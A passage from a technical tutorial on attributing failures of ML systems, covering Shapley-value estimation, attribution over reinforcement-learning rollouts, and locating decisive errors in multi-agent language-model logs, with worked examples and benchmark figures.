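Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values for a similar reason. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression using only three of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave the other seven some of the credit. They also found a practical problem with taking conditional averages directly from data. If no other record shares any exact value with the failing case, the only matching record is the failing case itself. Whichever feature is added first then gets the whole difference, so all the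 features end up with equal Shapley values. Counting nearly equal values as matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how close the values must be.

Marginal draws, however, can combine values that never occur together, such as one reading that shows a rod falling fast to the right and another that shows it at rest. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, points out that a model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise, and a few outliers in which the first five features disagree with the rest, then trained a model to detect the outliers. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest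 Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different records created new outliers that distorted the Shapley values. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often, although in this test the researchers could use the true distribution instead of estimating it.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but the marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

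The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A second model that outputs x₂ instead of x₁ would be indistinguishable from the first on recorded data, and conditional Shapley values would give both the same explanation. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage. But if the sensor behind x₁ breaks, only the first model fails, and an engineer looking for the faulty input needs an explanation that distinguishes the two models.

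Fixed or marginal values therefore suit questions about the model, such as which reading made the policy coast, while conditional values suit questions about the data, such as which readings carry information about coming failures. Another experiment by Frye and colleagues supports using conditional values this way. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues for conditional values because the other two overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics, but an engineer diagnosing a failure often wants to know about the algebra.

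The choice between conditional and marginal draws doesn't matter when features are independent, because the two have the same distribution. The pendulum's 40 pushes are independent if the simulator draws each one separately. For dependent features, Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the Shapley values within a group. In the example above, x₁ and x₂ together get 0.5 with either kind of draw.

Another option uses knowledge about which features cause others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If a heavy load also heats the brakes, for example, load would get credit for its direct effect and for its effect through brake temperature. This requires a causal model of the features, which the engineer may not have. Conditional values also require an estimate of the conditional distribution, which is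 usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

### Sampling orders

With d features, the exact calculation needs the scores of all 2ᵈ coalitions, which is impractical for the pendulum's 40 pushes. *Permutation sampling* uses a random selection of orders instead:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their failing values one by one in that order, running the system after each change.
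3. Credit each feature with the change in score when it switches.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's credits.

With m orders, the standard error of a feature's average is

s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of its credit between orders. In the braking system, glare's credit is 1.0 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so s = 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many orders. Load always gets 0.2, so a single order is enough for it. The credits add up to 1.2 in every order, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

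All orders of the 40 pushes share the baseline run and the failing run, so each order needs 39 new rollouts. A hundred orders take 3,902 rollouts, or about 32.5 hours at 30 seconds each. Averaging each coalition over 20 marginal draws would increase this to about 27 days. Drawing one new set of replacement values for each order gives the same answer on average and takes about as long as a fixed baseline, but it increases s.

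A simple improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. If glare comes before blur in one, it comes after blur in the other, so the average credit is exactly 0.5 after a single pair. One pair gives exact values for any system with no interactions among more than two features. For the pendulum, a pair takes 80 rollouts.

### KernelSHAP and its successors

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the numbers φ that best predict the score of each coalition as a sum over its members, and it minimises

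Σ_S k(S) · [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ]²

with the weights

k(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which means that the prediction has to be exact for those two.

In the braking system, the other six coalitions each have a weight of ⅓. Since φ₀ = 0 and the attributions have to total 1.2, we can call the value for glare and for blur a, which leaves 1.2 − 2a for load. The sum of squared errors is then

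2a² + 2(2a − 1)² + 2(a − 1)²

which is smallest at a = 0.5. The regression therefore gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the exact Shapley values. It doesn't predict the scores well, however. With glare alone, it predicts 0.5 and the actual score is 0.

With many features, the engineer runs a random sample of coalitions and fits the regression to those. The weights determine how often each coalition size is sampled. For the 40 pushes, coalitions of one push appear about ten times as often as coalitions of 20, even though there are billions more coalitions of 20. According to *Adalina* (2026), the number of model calls needed to guarantee a given total error grows in proportion to d·log d for two unbiased versions of KernelSHAP and in proportion to d for the paper's own method, where d is the number of features. Sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth of the exact calculation.

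Later methods mostly try to get more accurate estimates from the same number of calls. Leverage SHAP solves the same regression but changes how often it draws coalitions of each size, then reweights the sample to correct for the change, as *RelShap* (2026) explains. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits a simpler model to the sampled scores, computes that model's Shapley values, and uses sampling only to correct the remaining error.

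Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. A coalition's score equals half the sum of its score and its complement's, plus half the difference between them. Shapley values depend only on the differences, so pairing removes a source of noise. Their method, OddSHAP, fits a model to these differences alone. They compared estimators on several datasets, usually with about 100 calls per feature.

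| Method | Mean squared error, 30 features | 60 features | 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00011 | 0.00013 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000032 | 0.000026 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.00030 | 0.0000097 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.0000016 | 0.13 |

The columns come from different models with outputs on different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column. With 60 features, the error of permutation sampling is about 80 times that of OddSHAP. The squared error of permutation sampling halves when the number of orders doubles, so it would need about 80 times as many calls to match OddSHAP. These are the developers' own tests, and the ranking of the methods varies. RegressionMSR did worse than plain permutation sampling with 30 features, but it did better than OddSHAP on two other datasets.

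### Decision trees and learned estimators

For a decision tree, an exact calculation is fast. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, treat a tree as the sum of its leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. A coalition reaches a leaf only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. If a leaf has the value c and requires r features to be present and l to be absent, the Shapley values are

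c · (r − 1)! · l! / (r + l)! for each feature that must be present

−c · r! · (l − 1)! / (r + l)! for each feature that must be absent

and zero for every other feature. The braking system has the same coalition scores as two small trees. One has a leaf worth 1.0 that requires glare and blur, which gives each of them 1.0 · 1!/2! = 0.5. The other has a leaf worth 0.2 that requires load. Adding up the leaves of a large tree, or of many trees, takes time in proportion to their size, with no need to try the coalitions.

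Tree SHAP, the best-known software of this kind, originally used its own method for modelling absent features. Frye and colleagues found that its values were close to marginal ones but gave extra credit to features that the tree tests early. According to Janzing and colleagues, the software has since switched to marginal values, so two versions can give different explanations of the same tree.

No comparable shortcut exists for neural networks in general, and a counting argument suggests why. With marginal draws, the Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who could compute them exactly could also find the average output. Suppose a network has 40 independent on/off inputs, each equally likely to be on or off, and outputs 1 when they satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its average output by 2⁴⁰ gives the number of input combinations that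 satisfy the formula, and nobody knows an efficient way to count these for every formula. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) studies which cases are tractable, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) adds results on cases in which even approximation is hard.

Sampling is still useful because it only has to limit the absolute error. A standard error of 0.05 may be small enough for the features that matter most, but it is of little use for a feature whose true value is 0.001.

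An *amortised* estimator does most of its computation in advance. The engineer computes Shapley values for many inputs, then trains a second model to predict them directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one for text classifiers, motivated by the finding that sampling with a different random seed often changes which words rank highest, especially in long texts. About 5,000 training examples were enough for accurate estimates. But if each example took 2,000 calls to the classifier, that would be 10 million calls before the first explanation, and every new classifier needs its own training set. That much computation can be worthwhile for monitoring a system that produces thousands of failures, but not for explaining one recorded crash. FastSVERL applies a similar idea to policies.

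### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

More samples bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but the exact value can itself be misleading. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva wrote the proofs described earlier about irrelevant features, and published similar results in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds that an irrelevant feature can have the largest value.

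A small example of the same kind has two on/off features, each on half of the time. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is on. When x₁ is off, the output is 0 if x₂ is on and 4 if x₂ is off. Suppose both are on, so the output is 1. Here x₁ guarantees the output by itself, and changing x₂ has no effect. With marginal draws, the four scores are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x₁ | 1 |
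| x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding x₁ first lowers the score by 0.5, and adding it second raises the score by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the irrelevant x₂ first lowers the score by 1, and adding it second leaves the score unchanged, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes this kind of result to the value function and proposes properties for a better one. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the critics, agrees that Shapley values as such are not at fault. In the example, we could set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 1 and that of x₂ is 0. The drawback is the computation required, because checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its value functions are at least as hard to compute as the earlier ones.

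*The Explanation Game* also claims that its results cast doubt on the conclusions of thousands of papers. The proofs don't establish this, because they show that such functions exist, not how often trained networks behave like them. The −0.5 for x₂ correctly measures how knowing x₂ changes the expected output, averaged over the two orders. But an engineer who used it to choose a repair would change x₂ and see no effect. A single run with x₂ switched off would reveal the mistake.

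### Thousands of inputs to a language model

Prompts for language models often contain hundreds or thousands of words, and their meaning depends on how those words combine. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it makes little sense to attribute a positive rating to "never" and "fails" separately. But a prompt of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that compute every interaction, such as Faith-Shap, were practical only for about 20 inputs.

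SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually have much effect. It writes the score as a *Fourier transform*, a sum of terms that change sign whenever one of their features switches between present and absent. For the braking system, with s = 1 for an absent feature and s = −1 for a present one, the transform is

v = 0.35 − 0.25·s₁ − 0.25·s₂ − 0.10·s₃ + 0.25·s₁·s₂

Only five of the eight possible terms are nonzero. The formula also gives the Shapley values. For each feature, we take the terms that contain it and have an odd number of features, divide each term's coefficient by its number of features, add the results and multiply by −2. For glare, this gives −2 × (−0.25) = 0.5.

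SPEX finds the important terms without trying them all by removing chosen sets of words from the prompt. Each set of runs adds the Fourier terms into 256 groups, most of which contain at most one large term. SPEX then changes which words are missing and observes when each group's total changes sign, which identifies the words in the large term. It borrows this step from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX needs about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ n calls to the model for n inputs, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 words.

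*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reduces the number of calls by also using the fact that when three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the smaller terms that this pattern predicts were among the strongest. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them on the model's outputs for randomly masked prompts and then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in the tests.

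ProxySHAP, a successor by Thies and colleagues, calculates interactions directly from the leaves, which is much faster for deep trees. It can also correct the trees' errors by sampling, but for interactions the correction sometimes adds more noise than it removes. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and interactions involve up to k of them. For interactions among up to three of 1,000 words, that means far more than a million calls.

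| Method | Inputs | Model calls | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | About 1,000 | About 20,000 for 100 inputs | Up to 20% better than methods without interactions |
| ProxySPEX | 60 to 512 in tests | About a tenth of SPEX's for equal accuracy | About 15–25% better than a linear model |
| ProxySHAP | Thousands | 2,048 in an image-and-text example | Lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets |

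The accuracy figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX are values of R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts when random words are missing. The braking system's three Shapley values reach an R² of only 0.37 over its eight coalitions, and adding the interaction between glare and blur raises this to 1, a perfect score. However, a random coalition leaves out about half of the words, so an explanation can predict the model's response to such incomplete text well and still be less reliable near the full prompt, where the failure happened. Both methods also replace missing words with a mask marker, which is a fixed baseline and may itself distort the model's output.

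Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people and there was no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that those two occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", had a joint effect that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model responded to the familiar wording of the original puzzle and did not account for the change. Rewording the story without those four words would test this explanation.

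SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX does worse when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same features. An engineer can check for such problems by measuring R² on coalitions held out from fitting. If R² is low, the listed interactions may not reflect how the model works.

### What to report with the values

A Shapley value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the engineer modelled absent features. The engineer should report the baseline, or the data used for the draws and whether the draws were marginal or conditional. The engineer should also report the number of orders or coalitions, the random seed, the software version and a standard error for each value. For the braking system, the result might be 0.47 ± 0.05 for glare, 0.53 ± 0.05 for blur and 0.20 for load, from 100 random orders with absent features set to 0.

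The observed difference between blur and glare is 0.06, but its standard error is 0.10, so these numbers don't show that blur matters more. The standard error would be 0.07 if the two errors were independent. It is larger because any order that gives 1.0 to glare gives nothing to blur, so the errors always point in opposite directions. To compare two features, the engineer should therefore take the difference between their credits in each order and calculate the standard error from those differences.

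## Explaining an outcome that took many steps to develop

Shapley values can divide up the outcome of a whole rollout as well as a single output. Explaining the last action can miss the cause, as in the refund example.

### The point of no return

Suppose that, for small tilts, the pendulum in example A obeys

θ″ = 9θ − u

where θ is the rod's angle to the right in radians, 9θ is the acceleration due to gravity and u is the leftward acceleration from the motor, which is at most 1.8. Let ω be the angular velocity and z = θ + ω/3. With the motor at full torque, z changes at the rate

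z′ = 3(z − 0.2)

Full torque brings z down only if z is below 0.2. Above that, z grows even at full torque, and the rod will fall unless a later push happens to help.

Now suppose three of the 40 pushes are large, all to the right, and the rest are negligible. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the policy applies full torque until z returns to zero.

| Step of the push | z before | z after | Tilt at that moment |
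|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The tilt passes the limit of 0.5 radians at step 29. Nothing the motor did after step 17 could have prevented this, even though the rod leaned by less than 4 degrees at that step. If the engineer explains the torque at step 28, the attribution shows that the angle and velocity made the policy push left as hard as it could, which was the right action.

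The engineer finds the point of no return by restarting the simulator from recorded states with all later pushes set to zero. The rod recovers from its state at step 16 but not from its state just after the push at step 17. A binary search over the steps takes at most six replays, provided no later push returned the rod to a state from which it could recover.

The engineer can also repeat the run with all the pushes, but with a better controller in place of the policy. Here no controller could do better without foreseeing the pushes, because the policy was already at full torque from step 12. Retraining would therefore not prevent this fall, but a 50% stronger motor would, because it raises the limit on z from 0.2 to 0.3.

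### Attributing the fall to the pushes

Gradients through the rollout can vanish or explode, so the engineer may prefer to compute Shapley values, treating each push as a feature and replaying the rollout with the pushes outside each coalition set to zero. Replaying every coalition of 40 pushes is impractical, but grouping the pushes into eight blocks of five reduces the number of replays to 256, which take just over two hours.

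The policy has to run in every replay, because even a deterministic policy applies different torques once a push is removed. Suppose the policy recovered from the push at step 12 in another run, and the engineer removes that push but reuses the recorded torques. At first z is 0.15 lower than in the recording, and the gap grows by 16% per step. After ten steps it reaches 0.67, and the rod falls to the left even though no push sent it that way.

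Each coalition therefore needs its own rollout. If the simulator can save and restore its state, coalitions that begin with the same blocks can share the simulation of those blocks. The 256 rollouts then require simulating 510 blocks instead of 2,048, which cuts the time to about 32 minutes.

In the replays, the rod falls whenever the push at step 17 occurs together with the push at step 12 or step 22. With a yes/no score, the Shapley values are ⅔ for block 4 (steps 16–20), ⅙ each for block 3 (steps 11–15) and block 5 (steps 21–25), and zero for the other blocks.

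Block 5 gets ⅙ even though its push came after the point of no return. In coalitions without the push at step 12, the push at step 22 is what topples the rod, and Shapley values average over those coalitions too. The engineer can take block 5 off the list of features, but the result then depends on what happens to its pushes:

| Treatment of block 5 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
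| Feature like the others | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |
| Pushes always as recorded | 0 | 1 | – |
| Pushes always zero | ½ | ½ | – |

Setting the pushes in block 5 to zero explains how the rod passed the point of no return at step 17, which required both earlier pushes. Keeping the block 5 pushes as recorded is better for choosing a repair, because it shows that removing only the push at step 12 would not have prevented the fall.

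The engineer can then split block 4 into its five pushes. Using these pushes and the other seven blocks as features takes 4,096 rollouts, or about 34 hours. Keeping only blocks 3 and 5 alongside the pushes reduces this to 128 rollouts and about an hour. The answer is the same if the five omitted blocks have no effect. The push at step 17 gets the whole ⅔.

### Attributing the outcome to what the policy observed

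Pushes come from outside the policy, so their shares do not show which observations the policy used well or badly. SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which Beechey and colleagues first published in 2023, attributes behaviour, outcomes and predictions to the features of one state at a time. It defines the value of a coalition C in state s as follows:

Behaviour: π̃(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

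Outcome: ṽ(C) = the expected return from s if the policy acts by π̃(C) whenever it is in s, and normally elsewhere

Prediction: v̂(C) = E[v̂(S) | S_C = s_C]

π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, and v̂(S) is the estimated return. The averages cover states that match s on the features in C, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it.

At the second junction in the road-sign example, turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1. With neither feature, the car turns each way half the time, so its expected return is 4.

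| What is explained at the second junction | Both features | Either one | Neither | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

The sign is worth 5 points to the car but raises the value estimate by only 0.5. The estimate averages over states in which the car has full information and always turns correctly, so it never includes the wrong turn that the sign prevents. Attributing the value estimate therefore does not explain the outcome.

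A feature's share of the outcome and its share of the prediction can even have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess costs 1 point. The player guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. Beechey and colleagues find that this clue has a large positive share of the outcome, because it helps the player choose the next guess. Its share of the prediction is negative, because it leaves two possible codes, AB and BA, and an expected return of −0.5, whereas learning that neither letter was correct would have left only BB and an expected return of 0. An engineer who attributed the prediction might conclude that the clue had hurt the player.

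These shares also depend on what the policy is assumed to do without a feature. If the car ignored distance and guessed whenever it could not see the direction, direction would get the full 5 points at the second junction. Because SVERL hides features in only one state, an engineer who doesn't know where a long rollout went wrong has to repeat the analysis for many states. Averaging the results over all the states the policy visits doesn't help explain behaviour or predictions, since Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero.

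### FastSVERL

The exact calculation needs every coalition of features and, for each one, an average over all states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate these quantities. Explaining outcomes takes three of them:

1. A behaviour network receives a state with some features blanked out and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that look the same on the remaining features, so minimising its squared error leads it to their average, π̃(C).
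2. A value network learns the return when the policy has partial information in the state being explained and full information elsewhere. The state and the coalition are extra inputs, so a single network covers all of them.
3. A Shapley network predicts the shares of all the features at once, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. A final correction makes the shares add up.

The training data should come from the policy being explained. If only runs of an older policy are available, FastSVERL weights each recorded step by the current policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the older policy's. For example, an action that the older policy chose 20% of the time and the current one chooses 80% of the time gets a weight of 4. In tests, this weighting reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data. It also can't make up for states that the older policy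 never visited.

The engineer can train the explanation networks alongside a policy that is still learning, so that they keep up with its changes. When Beechey and Şimşek made one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply as the policy improved, but it stayed relatively low when they made 10 or 50.

In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, all three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 against the exact values. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with the behaviour shares of 0.25 in the road-sign example.

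In versions of the game with 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states, the behaviour network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number of updates hardly changed as the game grew, but nobody can check the accuracy of the shares at that size. A variant that replaces the behaviour network with single sampled states halved the training time for behaviour explanations and was more accurate in the small game.

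### Finding the critical steps

Other methods look for the time steps that decided the outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict the final reward from a record of the whole episode. It combines a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, with an interpretable predictor that shows which steps the prediction depends on. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the observed rewards y:

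log p(y | X) ≥ E_q[log p(y, f | X) − log q(f)]

where X is the set of episodes, f the unknown function that the Gaussian process models and q an approximation to its distribution. The full derivation in the *EDGE* supplement also includes inducing points, a small set of representative points that keep the computation manageable.

A step can predict a failure without having caused it. The pendulum's tilt at step 28 predicts the fall almost perfectly, but no torque at that step could have prevented it.

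*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network that, at each step, either keeps the policy's action or replaces it with a random one. This network learns to replace as many actions as possible while leaving the final reward nearly unchanged. The steps where it keeps the original action are the critical ones. According to *RICE* (2024), *StateMask*'s training procedure needed a specially designed objective. *RICE* uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and adds a bonus whenever the network replaces an action. A state's importance is then the probability that the network keeps the policy's action there.

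For the pendulum, such a network could replace any torque after the point of no return, since the rod falls anyway. Those steps would get low importance even though they predict the fall well.

An engineer can test a list of critical steps by changing the actions at those steps and replaying the rollout. If the steps are critical, the reward should change more than it does when the same number of randomly chosen steps are altered. This test works best on successful runs. In a run that already fails, random actions rarely make the result worse, so the engineer should try better actions instead and see whether any prevents the failure.

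### Which agent and which step

In systems of several language-model agents, the record of a rollout is a log of messages and tool calls. Developers often cannot judge one entry by itself. One developer interviewed for *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that later actions may make up for a failed one.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 such systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it and continuing correctly from there would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they use the earliest. Three experts identified these mistakes by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion. The labels are therefore careful judgements about what would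 have happened, and were not confirmed by replaying the tasks with the mistakes corrected.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. GPT-4o named the right agent most often (53.5% of the time) when it read the whole log, and the right step most often (14.2%) when it read step by step. Random guessing finds the right step about 11.6% of the time. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and step accuracy was close to zero with all three methods on logs of more than about 90 steps.

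The results were more useful in aggregate. On the benchmark's hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An engineer could use the aggregate results to decide which agent to examine first, even when the answers for individual logs are unreliable.

Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map how each step uses information from earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and which later steps they affected, and chooses the decisive step. In one log, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent leaves out a film when comparing two rankings, and step 19 reports five shared films instead of six. DeFA links these three steps and correctly picks step 16, because the table retrieved at step 12 contained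 the missing film.

| Method on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2, step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The random and GPT-4o rows average the results for two kinds of system, while the GLM-5.2 rows pool all 184 logs, so small differences between the two groups mean little. DuoTrace, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filters out irrelevant steps before another method, here CORRECT, chooses one. The comparison suggests that the improvement in finding the exact step comes partly from using a newer model but more from the way the log is analysed.

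DeFA helps much less when an engineer only needs to know roughly where the error is. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of logs, compared with 68.5% for reading the whole log at once. Three steps is also a wide margin in this benchmark, because many of its logs have ten steps or fewer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the right agent is a coarser test than finding the right step, since one agent may act many times in a log. The step usually matters more for repair, because someone who knows only that the web-browsing agent failed somewhere in 100 messages still has most of the reading to do.

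Accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. On 300 logs from Who&When Pro, in which researchers injected the errors, DeFA found the right step in 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for simply reading the whole log. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to rank the steps, reports 84% on one benchmark and 27% on part of another. Injecting errors lets researchers know exactly where they are, but these errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

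Reading whole logs with a large model also takes a lot of computation. In the original tests on the hand-built system, the step-by-step method used about 88,000 tokens per log. *StepFinder* (2026) reduces the computation by using a language model only to turn each step into numbers, which a smaller network then scores. Another option is to train a smaller model for the task. AgenTracer, described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), learned from about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a method that doesn't need them.

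### Does the same error happen again?

Finding the decisive step doesn't show whether the agent tends to make that mistake or the task was unusual. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving the same agent new tasks. For each failure, a language model proposes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, when it occurred in the task, the condition that triggered it and a correction. ProbeAgent then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format.

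Suppose an agent analyses a CSV file and stops without saving its report. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer as JSON. If it computes the answer but again saves nothing, the error has recurred. A wrong calculation would be a different error, so it would not count as a recurrence.

A language model judges whether each sibling run repeats the error. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, and to the specific task if it recurs in none. Any rate in between is weak evidence. With fewer than three siblings, ProbeAgent gives no verdict.

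Huang and colleagues collected 239 proposed explanations and tested 119 of them:

| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour. An engineer who changed an agent after reading one failed log would often be fixing a problem that rarely happens elsewhere.

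An explanation may be right even if the error does not recur, because the error may be infrequent. ProbeAgent runs each task three times and counts a sibling if the error appears in any run. If an agent makes a mistake in 20% of runs, there is a 49% chance that the mistake appears in a given sibling. With three siblings, there is a 48% chance that ProbeAgent attributes the mistake to the agent and a 13% chance that it attributes it to the task. Recurrence does not confirm the trigger, since the agent might make the same mistake without it. An engineer can check this by also running similar tasks that lack the trigger.

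The sibling tasks can be faulty. ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes each new task and that doing nothing fails it, and a separate language model then reviews the task. Over 1,451 attempts to build tasks, the automatic checks rejected 349 and the review rejected another 638. The most common fault, present in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Without the review, many of these tasks would have given misleading results about the agent.

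ProbeAgent also groups failures that have the same cause. From 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, it produced 536 descriptions, such as researching until the run ends without creating the required file. Two people checked 30 failures. They accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and rejected a similar but wrong one 83% of the time. This shows that the descriptions fit the failures, but not that they identify the causes. The sibling tests provide more direct evidence about causes, but they covered only half of the proposed explanations.

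## Testing an explanation before acting on it

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network actually computed. A convincing explanation may not be faithful. For example, if a network misreads a road sign, an engineer may accept a map that highlights the sign simply because a person would look there too. The checks below are ordered roughly by effort, from a few extra passes through the network to training a new one. Changing the blamed feature and replaying the failure comes last because it can take a lot of work on a real vehicle, although it may take only a few rollouts in a simulator.

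### Numerical checks

The engineer first checks that the software has calculated the attributions correctly. For integrated gradients, the attributions should add up to within about 5% of the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. Sampled Shapley values always add up to the difference in score, so the engineer instead repeats the calculation with a new random seed. If the order of the top features changes, the sample is too small.

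Recomputing the attributions with a second baseline shows how much they depend on the baseline. In the braking system of example B, switching baselines can change glare's attribution from 0.33 to 1.0.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists a further measure, *infidelity*, which compares the attributions with the effect of actual changes to the input. If the changes consist of resetting a random set R of features to the baseline, it is

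E[(Σ_{i∈R} φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x with R reset)])²]

For the braking failure, the average infidelity over all seven sets is 0.86 for gradient times input, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.14 for Shapley values. The Shapley values are exact, but their infidelity is still above zero because no three numbers can reproduce the interaction between glare and blur. Infidelity is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for accepting or rejecting a single one.

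Passing these checks means the arithmetic is right, but the numbers may still not measure what the engineer wants to know, such as how much a repair would help.

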